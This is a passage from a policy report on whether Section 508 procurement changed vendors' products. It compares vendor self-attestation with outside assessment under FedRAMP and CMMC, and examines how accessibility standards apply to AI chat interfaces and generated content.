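A better study would have the same people test a random sample of federal technology and similar technology from organisations with no comparable duty. Researchers could also compare ordinary federal systems with the exempt national security systems, if agencies let them. Both comparisons could still underestimate the law's effect on commercial software. If a vendor added keyboard access to win a federal contract and then sold the same version to everyone, the study would find no difference between federal and private customers' software.

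## Judging whether vendors changed what they sell

In response to federal demand, vendors clearly published accessibility reports, and some hired accessibility staff and changed particular products. It is much harder to show that the law made commercial software more accessible for all buyers, not just federal agencies.

### Reports and staff

Section 508 almost certainly caused vendors to publish accessibility reports. According to *Federal Regulation Creates Economic Incentives For Competition, Innovation Among Technology Companies* (Ruby, 2003), federal buyers needed the information for their market research, and an industry group chaired by Microsoft led the work on the VPAT to supply it. Ruby handled regulatory affairs for Microsoft's accessibility group. By June 2004, companies had posted hundreds of completed VPATs on their websites, according to Route Fifty's *Another View* (2004).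 But DeLancey found errors in almost every report she checked, so the number of reports is weak evidence of how accessible the products were.

Ruby argued that public reports also made vendors compete, because each could see which features its rivals were adding. eWeek's *A Federal Web Accessibility Mandate Generates Corporate Interest* provides a little support for this, citing a consultant who said companies typically asked how their competitors were doing on accessibility.

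There is less evidence about accessibility staff. Government Executive's *Access Granted* (2002) reports that Hewlett-Packard set up special offices to review all its products against the standards. The Social Security Administration's accessibility director told Ruby that many companies now had accessibility groups and testing processes. Microsoft's accessibility program was already 12 years old in 2002, so the 1998 amendment can't have created it. The amendment may have given the program's staff more influence, since Ruby said the paperwork had helped some product teams notice gaps.

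Other vendors did very little. A year after enforcement began, some hadn't checked their products against the standards. Ruby conceded in 2003 that many companies, especially smaller ones, didn't know about the VPAT or thought the law didn't apply to them.

### Products that changed around 2001

Government Executive named two products that vendors had made more accessible by June 2002. Adobe had added a feature to Acrobat that helped authors create pages a screen reader could read, and Xerox had adjusted DocuShare, a document management program, to work better with screen readers. Both were sold commercially, so private customers probably benefited too. An Access Board specialist had also visited companies including IBM, Apple and Novell to discuss accessible design, but the article names no product that those three changed.

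Vendors had little time to prepare. In *Disabled Web Access Made Easier*, published weeks before the June 2001 deadline, Ruby said the law would "raise the bar for industry" but that some Microsoft products wouldn't meet every standard in time. The Access Board had published its standards only six months before the deadline, and technology products often took 18 to 24 months to design. A product designed from scratch to meet the final standards would have reached the market in the second half of 2002. If an accessible feature was already on sale in mid-2001, its maker either anticipated the standards or had another reason to add it.

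A vendor can also satisfy an agency without changing what other customers get. In 2001 the Social Security Administration bought 100 high-speed copiers and chose a model with Braille labels that people could operate from a wheelchair. Each cost $695 more than a less accessible model. The incentive worked as intended, but the labels and lower displays were optional extras, so a private buyer who didn't order them got a less accessible copier.

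Software vendors are more likely to sell everyone the same product. Ruby wrote that Microsoft built one version of each product for government, business and home users, and tested it against the federal standards. If so, any feature Microsoft added for agencies also reached its other customers. But Microsoft was an interested party, and Ruby gave no measurements from before and after the law.

Ruby also quoted an April 2003 speech in which Erkki Liikanen, a European commissioner, said a European mobile phone maker had named Section 508 as its main reason for considering accessibility. That suggests the law influenced companies outside the United States, but Liikanen didn't identify the manufacturer or describe any product it had changed.

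### Costs and benefits of the 2017 standards

The U.S. Access Board's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2017), by the consultancy Econometrica, is the most detailed official estimate of what the standards cost and achieve. It covers only the effects, from 2018 to 2027, of replacing the old standards with the new ones. The table gives yearly values in millions of 2017 dollars, at a 7 percent discount rate.

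| | Expected | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity of federal employees with disabilities | 47.7 | 18.2–151.8 |
| Fewer phone calls to agencies | 21.9 | 10.9–32.8 |
| Time the public saves on federal websites | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| **Total benefits** | **72.4** | **32.0–187.4** |
| Technology that agencies produce themselves | 93.8 | 60.4–150.1 |
| Technology that agencies buy | 79.0 | 51.1–126.1 |
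| Telecommunications makers' support websites | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| **Total costs** | **182.4** | **121.0–285.7** |

The expected costs exceed the expected benefits by $110 million a year, and benefits exceed costs only in the most favourable scenario. The Board still concluded that the benefits justified the costs, because gains such as independence and equality couldn't be given a dollar value. For the website estimate, Econometrica valued people's time at $10 an hour and assumed that someone with a disability unrelated to vision would save, on average, about 40 seconds a year. It assigned no value to completing a transaction that had previously been impossible.

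The estimates for vendors have even less evidence behind them. To work out what vendors were already spending to comply with the old standards, Econometrica started with its estimate for technology that agencies produced themselves, $638.2 million a year. It calculated that agencies spent $0.836 on bought technology for every dollar they spent in-house, and assumed that accessibility took the same share of both:

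$638.2 million × 0.836 = about $534 million.

That figure is not based on any vendor's accounts. Even the in-house estimate depends partly on an assumption that federal developers spend 5 percent of their time on accessibility. The analysis calls the effect on manufacturers "particularly difficult to quantify" and includes no dollar value for improvements that reach vendors' private customers.

Econometrica also calculated that prices might rise by about 0.24 percent if makers of computer and telecommunications equipment, who ship $75.6 billion of it a year, bore the whole $182.4 million. If the true cost is close to that low, a vendor has little reason to keep a less accessible version for private customers, which makes Ruby's account of Microsoft more believable.

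### What states and Europe copied

Many states, public university systems and libraries adopted accessibility policies, which the Access Board's analysis found typically referred to the Section 508 standards or were partly based on them. A vendor whose product conformed for a federal agency could offer it to a state university with less extra work. But according to Government Technology's *Building a Standard*, some states adopted only parts of the standards and also required vendors to list what wasn't accessible, while at least one state wrote its own standards. Each variation could mean more work for a vendor and weaken the advantage of a common market. Ruby urged states that adopted similar rules to use the VPAT as well.

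Section 508 gave Europe an example of how to use public purchasing. Liikanen cited it in his 2003 speech when he suggested stronger accessibility requirements for European public buyers. The European standard, EN 301 549, followed in 2014. Disability World describes it as similar in structure to the current US standards, though the two don't match clause by clause. Both apply WCAG to websites and software and add functional performance criteria and chapters on hardware and support documentation.

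Foreign governments and American companies mostly took their web accessibility rules directly from WCAG rather than from Section 508, according to the Access Board's analysis. By 2017 Europe was also influencing the United States, because the Board aligned its new standards with Europe's, according to *About the ICT Refresh*. With several governments asking for similar improvements, it became harder to tell which buyer had prompted them.

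### Other reasons vendors might have improved

Section 255 of the Communications Act directly requires manufacturers of telecommunications equipment to make it accessible where this is "readily achievable", and a 2010 law added duties covering email, text messaging, video conferencing and mobile web browsers. AT&T's design policy mentions both Section 255 and Section 508, so even a company's own documents may not show which law prompted a change.

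Operating-system makers also made accessible software easier to write. Windows had an interface through which a program could pass information to a screen reader. In 2002 the research firm Gartner advised developers with scarce resources to comply with Section 508 by using it. A small vendor could therefore improve its product largely by relying on Microsoft's work. By 2017 such interfaces were standard in Windows and in Apple's OS X and iOS. The Access Board expected tools for creating websites and documents to keep improving even if it left its standards unchanged.

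Vendors also face pressure from universities, lawsuits and European law. Universities ask them for accessibility reports, as DeLancey's library did, and disabled customers can sue companies under civil rights laws, as Bashin did in California. EN 301 549 is now also the technical reference for the European Accessibility Act, which covers many products and services sold to the public.

A 2010 telecommunications law and a 2014 European standard can't explain the changes Adobe and Xerox had made by 2002. Federal purchasing plausibly explains those changes, because the timing fits and Microsoft was saying at the time that Section 508 had made accessibility a matter of competition. Software on sale today is subject to all these pressures at once. No study appears to isolate the effect of Section 508 on what vendors sell.

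### How researchers measured a similar effect in green building

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) shows what such a test would require. It examines California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard but did not require this of private developers. The standard was usually LEED, which awards points for features such as water efficiency. Like Section 508, these rules applied to the government's own purchases but might also change the private market.

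Cities that adopted such rules were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of them with 180 cities that had no such rule but had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses, which they used as a sign of residents' environmental preferences. The matched groups also turned out to be similar in income and education. They left out cities that imposed green building rules on private developers, and they ended their data in 2008, before a statewide green building policy took effect.

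Each year under a city's rule was associated with about 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED, nearly 30 percent of the cities' average total of 7.4 for 2001 to 2008. Neighbouring cities with no rule of their own gained about 0.15 more registrations a year than similar cities elsewhere. More architects, contractors and other professionals also qualified in LEED. Simcoe and Toffel think developers had been waiting for professionals to qualify, while professionals had been waiting for customers, and that government projects ended the wait by creating demand.

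When the researchers compared changes over time within the cities that adopted a rule and the cities matched to them, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant for neighbouring cities. Matching can't correct for unmeasured differences between cities.

A similar study of Section 508 could compare vendors that sold heavily to agencies with vendors that didn't. Researchers could install archived software from 1999 and 2004 and ask blind users to attempt the same tasks in each version. The table shows an invented result.

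| Share of tasks completed | 1999 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors with large federal sales | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Other vendors | 25% | 45% | +20 points |

The law's estimated effect is 10 points, because federal suppliers improved by 30 points and vendors with little federal business improved by 20. A study of federal suppliers alone would attribute all 30 points to the law. The estimate assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the law, which researchers could check by testing product versions from earlier in the 1990s.

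The comparison would be harder for software than for buildings, because software isn't confined to one city. Suppose a vendor with no federal customers copied keyboard controls that a rival had added for an agency. Section 508 would have improved both products, but the study would count the copied controls as a change that would have happened without the law, and so would underestimate the law's effect.

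Simcoe and Toffel also warn against applying their result to mature markets where government buys a small share. Federal, state and local governments accounted for 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, according to a 2003 estimate they cite.

### Buying power over AI developers

The federal share of leading AI developers' revenue is probably far lower. During its legal dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic projected that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone might be at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. When Anthropic filed draft papers for a stock market listing, its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

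If "hundreds of millions" means $200 million to $900 million, defence work would have been 0.4 to 1.9 percent of revenue at that rate. At $500 million, it would have been about 1.1 percent. Civilian agencies probably added little, because they could get Claude for a dollar or less under OneGov.

This estimate is rough because it compares a projection for the year with a later, fast-growing revenue rate. At the end of 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at $9 billion a year, the same $500 million would have been 5.6 percent of it. Government buying power can therefore shrink quickly even if agencies buy as much as before. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a requirement they all shared would matter far more to the company than one from the government.

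A small federal share limits how costly a requirement can be before a developer would rather lose the business. Suppose a developer earns $500 million of its $47 billion from agencies, which have a 50 percent chance of discovering a failure and a 50 percent chance of then refusing the product. The developer's expected loss from ignoring the requirement is

0.5 × 0.5 × $500 million = $125 million,

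or about 0.27 percent of its other revenue. It would gain by labelling its buttons properly or publishing test results, if these cost a few million dollars. It would lose by accepting a safety restriction that drove away even 1 percent of its private customers' spending, or $465 million.

The government can increase its influence through its contractors. Anthropic estimated that it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. Section 508 doesn't apply this kind of pressure because it doesn't cover technology that contractors buy for their own use.

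Losing federal business may also deter other customers. Anthropic described this risk to investors after the president told agencies to stop using its products, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Yet Quartz reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled, to over $30 billion, within months of the dispute. The company might have grown faster without the dispute, but it didn't need federal customers to grow.

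OpenAI's federal revenue does not appear to be public. Its September agreement with GSA discounts usage by 50 percent and waives a licence fee that is normally $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. These terms reduce what the company would lose if agencies left. But the offer also covers state, local and tribal governments, which together are a much larger market.

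More than a million US public servants already use ChatGPT, and the discount agreement could make it available to 23 million public-sector workers, according to OpenAI figures reported in *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로* (정, 2026). At the normal licence fee, licences for a million users would cost $180 million a year, and licences for 23 million would cost $4.1 billion. California obtained similar discounts for its state and local agencies in December, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*. If these governments adopted a common accessibility or safety requirement, a developer that failed to meet it could lose many of them as customers at once.

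## Choosing between vendor statements and outside assessment

Governments that adopt a common AI requirement can pressure developers only if they can tell which products meet it. Section 508 relies mostly on the vendor's own statement. For security, the federal government has used outside assessors for cloud services, a mix of self-assessment and outside assessment for defence contractors, and a signed form for software makers.

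### One assessment for many agencies

GSA runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services, meaning software and computing that agencies use over the internet. The program began operating in June 2012. It is meant to let every agency rely on one thorough security assessment of a service instead of repeating the work.

Under the original process, a provider found an agency to sponsor it. The provider then put in place the security controls for its service's risk level (low, moderate or high), documented them, and hired an independent assessor to test them. The sponsor reviewed the results and signed an authorisation to operate, an official's formal acceptance of a system's risks. FedRAMP then reviewed the file and listed the service, and other agencies could rely on the file when making their own decisions. GAO's *Cloud Security* counted 300 authorised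 services in April 2023 and 1,478 uses of those authorisations by 24 large agencies, or almost five per service.

Eight providers gave GAO estimates of the cost of getting listed, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because four of the eight left out labour and contractor support. One small business put its cost at $3 million, including staff, contractors, the assessor and changes to its infrastructure. At a 20 percent profit on federal sales, it would have to sell $15 million of services to recover that.

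FedRAMP authorisation was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) said it began fiscal year 2025 as "a program operating in crisis", with nearly 90 services waiting for final authorisation and plans to complete only 50 that year. At that pace, the last service in the queue would have waited about 1.8 years. A new provider could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it could find a sponsor.

FedRAMP says its requirements had also pushed providers to build separate government versions of their services that were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. Almost every service it authorised in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was one of these government versions. Section 508's supporters hope vendors will instead improve a single product for all customers.

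The requirement also did not keep out every unvetted service. OMB had told agencies to use FedRAMP, but nine large agencies reported in early fiscal year 2023 that they were using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised. GAO blamed OMB for not monitoring compliance adequately.

### The 2025–2026 redesign

FedRAMP cleared its backlog in fiscal year 2025, completing 131 authorisations and cutting its final review to under 30 days. It moved nearly all its staff to the task, but it also narrowed the review. Reviewers stopped trying to eliminate all risk and instead checked that agencies had the information to judge it themselves. The 30 days exclude the time a provider spends preparing and being tested. By about May 2026 there were 502 authorised services, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP hits 500 authorized cloud services*.

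FedRAMP designed a replacement process called 20x and opened it to all providers under new rules in June 2026 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). FedRAMP now makes the official assessment itself, so a provider doesn't need a sponsor. The old process closes to new applicants in June 2027.

The 20x process has four classes. Class A is the entry level, Classes B and C roughly replace the low and moderate levels, and FedRAMP planned to pilot Class D, for the most sensitive uses, in late 2026. A provider can qualify for Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report, in which a private auditor describes how well a company's controls worked over a period. Many cloud companies already have one. FedRAMP (2026) explained in July that once a federal agency uses the service, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. A small firm can therefore put off the expensive assessment until it has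 a federal customer, but that customer relies on a lighter check in the meantime.

For Classes B to D, an independent assessor must check the service at least once a year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to examine the security measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. If a provider claims that a firewall blocks certain traffic, the assessor confirms that the rule exists and then that the traffic is blocked. An accessibility tester would similarly check that the upload button has a label in the code and then try to upload a file with a screen reader.

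Assessors no longer recommend whether a service should be certified, and they may enforce only written requirements (FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*). Providers lose their certification if they fail to keep up with the continuing requirements, which include reading their email. FedRAMP added the email requirement after messages about an emergency security directive "systematically failed to reach" providers because of badly maintained inboxes (FedRAMP, 2026), even though those providers had passed an expensive assessment.

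### What certification covers in an AI service

In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing AI assistants for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to offer business features such as single sign-on, keep customers' data separate, either show demand from at least five large agencies or be recommended by the government's chief information officers, and be available through GSA's main contract program. It also had to be able to meet the FedRAMP 20x requirements within two months. None of the published criteria concerned accuracy, fairness or resistance to misuse (FedRAMP, 2025).

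ChatGPT was the first service on the priority list. By November 2026, ChatGPT and Gemini held certifications from the 20x pilot, and the AI search company Perplexity had earned the first full Class C certification (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Nearly 100 more products had started the process, including some from Anthropic.

These certificates are useful to the benefits agency, which doesn't want claimants' medical records to leak. But they don't show whether an assistant will invent a diagnosis when it summarises those records. In an earlier draft policy on new technologies, FedRAMP said that it does not certify the quality of what a service does.

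### How the Defense Department came to doubt self-reported scores

Defence contractors keep drawings, test results and other sensitive but unclassified information on their own networks. The Defense Department at first took their word that those networks were secure. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they weren't meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic (Schoemaker, 2024, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*).

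The department then began to distinguish three levels of confidence. A supplier's own assessment gave low confidence, a government review of its security plan gave medium, and an on-site check gave high. In each assessment, a supplier starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each of the 110 requirements it doesn't meet, so the lowest possible score is −203.

Audits of 117 suppliers, reported in 2022, still found hundreds of unmet requirements. If the auditors checked all 110 requirements at each firm, even 999 failures would be less than 8 percent of the total, but a single missing control can be enough to let an intruder in. In a survey of 300 suppliers the same year, 70 percent claimed to comply, but only 13 percent met the minimum. A survey is weaker evidence than an inspection, but a gap of 57 percentage points is very large.

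The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first version would have required outside assessment of most of its 221,286 suppliers before they could win a contract. Suppliers objected to the burden. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that private assessors would decide which companies could bid, and that this decision belongs to the government. The department cut the number needing outside assessment to 78,085.

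In the final version, each contract states the level a supplier needs. At Level 1, for basic contract information, the supplier checks itself against 15 requirements every year. Level 2, for more sensitive information, applies all 110 requirements. A few Level 2 contracts allow self-assessment, but most require the supplier to hire an accredited assessor, who reads its documents, interviews its staff and tests its systems. A supplier that scores at least 88 and has only minor gaps gets 180 days to close them. The certificate lasts three years, and a senior company official must affirm every year that the supplier still complies. Government assessors conduct the Level 3 assessments, which are for the most sensitive programs.

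CMMC became binding in new contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly through self-assessment. Contracting officers were scheduled to start requiring outside assessment at Level 2 a year later, according to GovBrief's *120-Minute Online Briefing*, an advertisement for a training session. GovBrief says roughly 80,000 firms need Level 2, of which only 270 held final certificates in late August 2025. To certify the rest within three years, assessors would have to complete about 510 a week. Demand will build gradually because the requirement is being added contract by contract, but a queue like FedRAMP's seems likely.

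### Settlements over false security claims

A supplier that knowingly reports a false score can face a False Claims Act case. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSE agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104, but in July 2022 an outside consultant told it the true score was −142. It didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after a government subpoena. In May 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that an internal system lacked required protections. That September, Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 to settle claims that included a false score.

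In the case most like a false accessibility report, the biotechnology company Illumina paid $9.8 million in July 2025 over allegations that it sold agencies genetic sequencing systems with security weaknesses while claiming that they met cybersecurity standards. The Justice Department contended that these claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a system. By the same reasoning, a false "Supports" on an ACR could be a false claim even if no blind employee had yet tried to use the product.

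The settlements didn't establish liability. All four cases began with whistleblowers who worked or had worked for the companies. Security weaknesses are hard to see from outside, so enforcement depends heavily on insiders. Accessibility failures are easier to detect, because any screen reader user can discover that an upload button doesn't work. False claims about AI error rates are harder to detect. An employee may notice one invented diagnosis, but can't tell from it whether the vendor lied about the rate.

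### The rise and fall of the software attestation form

The third arrangement relied on signed statements from vendors. In May 2021, after intruders had entered several agencies through a compromised update from the software company SolarWinds, President Biden ordered the government to require secure development practices from its software suppliers. OMB told agencies in 2022 to collect the statements from those suppliers, and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a common form for them in March 2024.

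The supplier's chief executive or an authorised employee signed the form, which covered how the company protected the systems on which it built software, where its components came from, and how it looked for vulnerabilities. A supplier that couldn't confirm that it followed a practice had to explain what it was doing instead and give a plan for fixing the gap. Suppliers could also submit an outside assessment instead of their own statement.

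Suppliers' security statements described their own processes, and the government had no routine way to check them. An executive order of January 2025 would have had CISA review evidence behind the statements, but another order removed that plan in June. In January 2026, OMB's memorandum M-26-05 withdrew the government-wide requirement for the statements, which OMB considered burdensome and aimed more at compliance than at security. Agencies may still ask for them where they think the risk justifies it. No public audit seems to have measured how many of the statements were false, so there is little evidence on whether requiring them improved security.

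### The arrangements compared

| | FedRAMP 20x, Classes B–D | CMMC Level 2, outside assessment | Software attestation form | Section 508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Independent assessor, then FedRAMP | Accredited assessor | The supplier | The vendor, and the agency if it tests |
| What they check | A cloud service's security measures and whether they work | 110 requirements on the supplier's network | Development practices | The product's conformance to technical standards |
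| How often | At least yearly | Every three years, with a yearly affirmation | Once, with notice if the statement stops being true | No fixed interval |
| Consequence of failure | No certification, or loss of it | No award of contracts that require it | Since January 2026, up to each agency | Refusal, repair or nothing, depending on the contract and the agency |
| Cost to a small supplier | $3 million at one firm under the old process | About $35,000 a year, plus the security work | Mostly staff time | Mostly staff time, more if it hires a tester |

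FedRAMP may cost less under the new process, but there are no comparable figures yet. The Defense Department estimates that CMMC costs a small firm about $105,000 over three years.

### When outside assessment is worth paying for

Vendor statements suit purchases where little can go wrong, or where the buyer will quickly notice a false claim. They let a ten-person company bid as soon as a large one can. But the defence audits suggest that when nobody checks, many suppliers claim to have done far more than they have.

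Schoemaker gives the Defense Department's draft estimates of the yearly cost to a company as $14,300 for self-assessment and $37,000 for outside certification, a difference of $22,700. Suppose that 40 percent of suppliers' statements are seriously wrong and an assessor would catch 80 percent of those. Outside assessment is then worth the extra money if

0.4 × 0.8 × harm > $22,700,

or when a false statement would do more than about $71,000 of harm. The first two figures are invented, but a tool that wrongly stops claimants' payments could easily pass that threshold, while one that suggests meeting times would not.

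Agencies can also save money by sharing an assessment. If ten agencies would each spend $50,000 testing the same case-management system, one $200,000 assessment that they all trust saves $300,000. The saving is smaller for AI products that each agency configures differently, because each agency has to repeat part of the testing.

The strongest objections to outside assessment are that it can shut out small firms and that assessors can drift into checking documents because documents are easier to check. A small firm must often pay for assessment before it knows whether it will win any business. The Department of Veterans Affairs has eased this problem by clarifying that a vendor doesn't need an existing FedRAMP certification to win a cloud contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). FedRAMP's instruction to look beyond screenshots suggests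 that the drift toward checking documents does occur.

Random checks are a cheaper alternative. Assessing 5 percent of 80,000 suppliers each year at $37,000 each would cost $148 million, compared with almost $3 billion for all of them. The penalty would have to exceed $2 million to make cheating unprofitable for a supplier that saved $100,000 by skipping the security work, assuming assessors caught every cheater they checked. MORSE's settlement was above that amount, but Georgia Tech's was not.

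Schoemaker recommends reserving audits for the riskier AI systems and leaving the final decision with the government. That seems right, as long as someone other than the vendor decides which systems are risky.

### Security-style oversight for accessibility

GSA asked Congress to consider using cybersecurity methods for Section 508, namely risk-based authorisation, continuous monitoring and mandatory reporting. It also advised agencies to include accessibility in the authorisation reviews they already conduct for security.

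At the benefits agency, an official would have to sign off on the new case-management system before it went live. If testers had found that the upload button didn't work with a keyboard, the official could refuse, or accept the problem in writing, set a deadline for fixing it, and give claimants another way to send documents. Someone would then retest the system after each update. This would address Section 508's main weakness, because the system couldn't launch until someone had looked at the test results. Mandatory reporting might also get answers from the agencies that ignore GSA's survey.

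Agencies would need far more staff to carry out the proposal unless they applied it selectively. If each review took 40 hours, reviewing all 47,104 software titles that agencies reported would take about 900 full-time workers for a year, almost four times the staff they reported for all their Section 508 work. Reviewing only the 5 percent of titles that matter most would take about 45 workers.

An official may also accept a risk too easily. A security breach can end the career of the person who accepted the risk, but the harm from an inaccessible form falls mainly on claimants the official will never meet. Publishing each acceptance, as OMB requires for waivers of its AI practices, would make careless ones more embarrassing. FedRAMP's history suggests that agencies should not review every change in advance. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that approval of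 a significant change took 4 to 12 months, which could keep accessibility repairs from users. FedRAMP now lets providers notify agencies of such changes instead of waiting for approval.

### What an accredited assessor could check in an AI product

Schoemaker argues that AI suits outside auditing because an assessor can examine one product, as with cloud services, without inspecting a company's entire network. That is true of some properties. To certify a property fairly, an assessor needs an identified version of the product, a definite pass mark, and a method that would usually give two competent assessors the same result.

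Security and data handling are already nearly ready for outside assessment. FedRAMP's assessors can examine whether a service separates customers' data and who can access it. They could also check a vendor's promise not to train models on agency data by inspecting its data pipelines and logs. Assessors can test an AI product's interface against WCAG as they would any other software's.

Accredited auditors also certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those auditors since July 2025. The auditors could confirm that a vendor ran the tests it promised and kept the results, but not that the product performs well.

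An assessor could already measure a model's error rate if the agency defined the task and set a limit, such as unsupported statements in at most 2 percent of medical summaries. An assessor could also test for fairness once the agency had chosen a measure. If the agency asked only for certification that a model is "fair" or "objective," the assessor would have to invent the standard first.

Resistance to misuse is less suitable for a certificate. An assessor can report that a named team spent 200 hours attacking a particular version and succeeded three times, but a simple "pass" would omit those details, and a new attack could make it obsolete the next day.

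Frequent model updates are a problem for all of these checks except the audit of the company. FedRAMP requires an applicant's evidence to show the service's status as verified within the previous seven days (FedRAMP, 2026). An AI scheme could similarly have the vendor rerun a fixed set of tests whenever the model changes. The assessor would keep some test cases secret and check once a year that the vendor is running the rest honestly.

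## Applying the existing accessibility rules to AI products

Section 508 covers software and websites and has no exception for AI. It applies to technology that an agency uses as well as technology it buys, so it covers an AI assistant that staff got through a free trial or a one-dollar OneGov deal.

Suppose the benefits agency wants a chatbot that answers claimants' questions and drafts letters to them. A blind claimant must be able to operate the chat window and read the letters with a screen reader. The chatbot should also understand and answer disabled claimants as well as it does everyone else. The standards cover the chat window fairly well and the letters in part, but they barely address the quality of the service.

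### What vendors report about their chat interfaces

Google (2025) published a detailed ACR in December 2025 for the education version of Gemini's web application. Its testers checked 31 pages and tasks with automated tools, by hand, and with the NVDA screen reader in Chrome. Google rated 37 of the 38 WCAG criteria that Section 508 requires (W3C has since dropped the other one). It rated 16 as "Supports", 17 as "Partially Supports" and four as "Not Applicable".

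The failures Google admitted affect basic use. Some functions, including some on the page for starting a new chat, don't work from the keyboard. On about two-thirds of the tested pages, a screen reader may not announce new or changed content, which is a serious problem in a product whose answers appear while the user waits. Google also found text with too little contrast, unlabelled form fields and generated videos without captions.

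Parts of the report contradict each other. For the criterion on whether assistive technology can identify controls, Google chose "Partially Supports" but wrote that "most, if not all" components fail. By the form's definitions, the rating should be "Does Not Support", unless the remark is a mistake. Google says in one row that generated videos lack captions and in another that the product contains no prerecorded multimedia. A note on the software chapter refers to Google Docs instead of Gemini. An agency should ask Google about these entries before relying on the report, which is also a year old.

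Other developers have published less about their main assistants. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists security audits and certificates for ChatGPT but no accessibility report, though the company may supply one on request. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (Amado-Salvatierra, 2026) also found no public accessibility report for ChatGPT. It lists a May 2026 report for the iOS app of Claude Enterprise, but an agency would learn little from that report about the website its staff use. None of the vendors' reports it lists covers the content the assistants generate.

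Microsoft has a searchable collection of accessibility reports for its products. According to its *Accessibility Conformance Reports*, Microsoft uses the Trusted Tester method, commonly supported by automated scans and tests with disabled people. Its subsidiary GitHub (2026) lists 12 reports for its Copilot coding assistant, because programmers may use Copilot in several editors, on a phone or in Microsoft Teams. These reports follow the WCAG edition of the VPAT, so a federal agency would still have to ask about the rest of the Section 508 standards. GitHub also warns that customising the product voids its conformance statement, and many agencies customise what they buy.

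### What screen reader users find

Chat interfaces were often less accessible a few years ago. *Accessibility of AI Interfaces* (McKnight 2023) compared several and reported minor concerns about Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing and moderate ones about ChatGPT. The rest were unusable for some students, mostly because of basic coding errors such as missing labels.

The leading AI products now do fairly well on automated accessibility scans. The literature review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) includes a study of 20 AI applications. A scanner found three errors each in ChatGPT and Copilot, and no contrast errors in either.

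A person with a screen reader finds different problems. In *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on claude.ai*, wiscer (2026) tested Anthropic's website with the NVDA screen reader in March. The most serious everyday problem was that the screen reader didn't announce when Claude had finished a reply, so after every question a blind user would have to go to the chat area and keep checking whether the text was complete. The screen reader also couldn't read the list of keyboard shortcuts at all, though keyboard users need it. In all, wiscer recorded one problem that made a task impossible, three that made tasks much harder and two smaller annoyances.

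This was one person's test of one version, and wiscer makes a browser extension that addresses several of these problems. But a blind NVDA user who commented on the article had written her own script to announce finished replies. She said the screen reader also kept rereading partial text as it arrived. She had reported the problems to Anthropic, and wrote that her script makes the site usable for her every day.

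### Where a changing answer fits in the standards

WCAG calls a message such as "Generating" or "Response complete" a status message. The criterion requiring software to pass these messages to a screen reader first appeared in WCAG 2.1, and Section 508 still uses version 2.0. Google therefore marks the criterion as outside Section 508, but reports that Gemini fails it on many pages. Google also reports this failure in its Section 508 table, under a rule requiring software to notify assistive technology of events, but that rule exempts some web applications. An agency that wants screen readers to announce status messages reliably should ask for the WCAG 2.1 criterion by name.

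The AI's answer has to meet the ordinary accessibility criteria. Its headings and tables need proper structure, and a Spanish reply on an English page needs a language code so that the screen reader switches languages. In *What your ACR has to say about the AI panel you shipped*, LoPresti (2026) explains that a vendor can't leave an AI panel out of its accessibility conformance report (ACR) if the panel opens on every page, because WCAG allows conformance claims only for full pages. LoPresti works for an accessibility company and is partly proposing its own methods, but the full-page rule comes from WCAG.

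WCAG makes some allowance for content that a website's owner doesn't control, such as visitors' comments. A vendor might argue that this covers a model's output because nobody can predict what the model will write. LoPresti doubts this would succeed, since the vendor chose the model, wrote its instructions and built the panel. He also found no guidance from W3C, GSA, the Access Board or the trade group behind the VPAT on how many times to test a prompt when the answer varies. A vendor could therefore try one prompt, get one well-structured table and enter "Supports".

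### Whether generated websites and documents conform

If agency staff publish a web page that a model wrote, the agency is as responsible for it as if an employee had written it. The best recent evidence on such pages comes from *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, a November 2026 study by Huq, Haider and colleagues. They had coding agents build 90 versions of a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal from ordinary descriptions that didn't ask for accessibility. They used four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which are slightly older than the best models now available. They then ran three accessibility checkers while a program clicked through each site as a user would.

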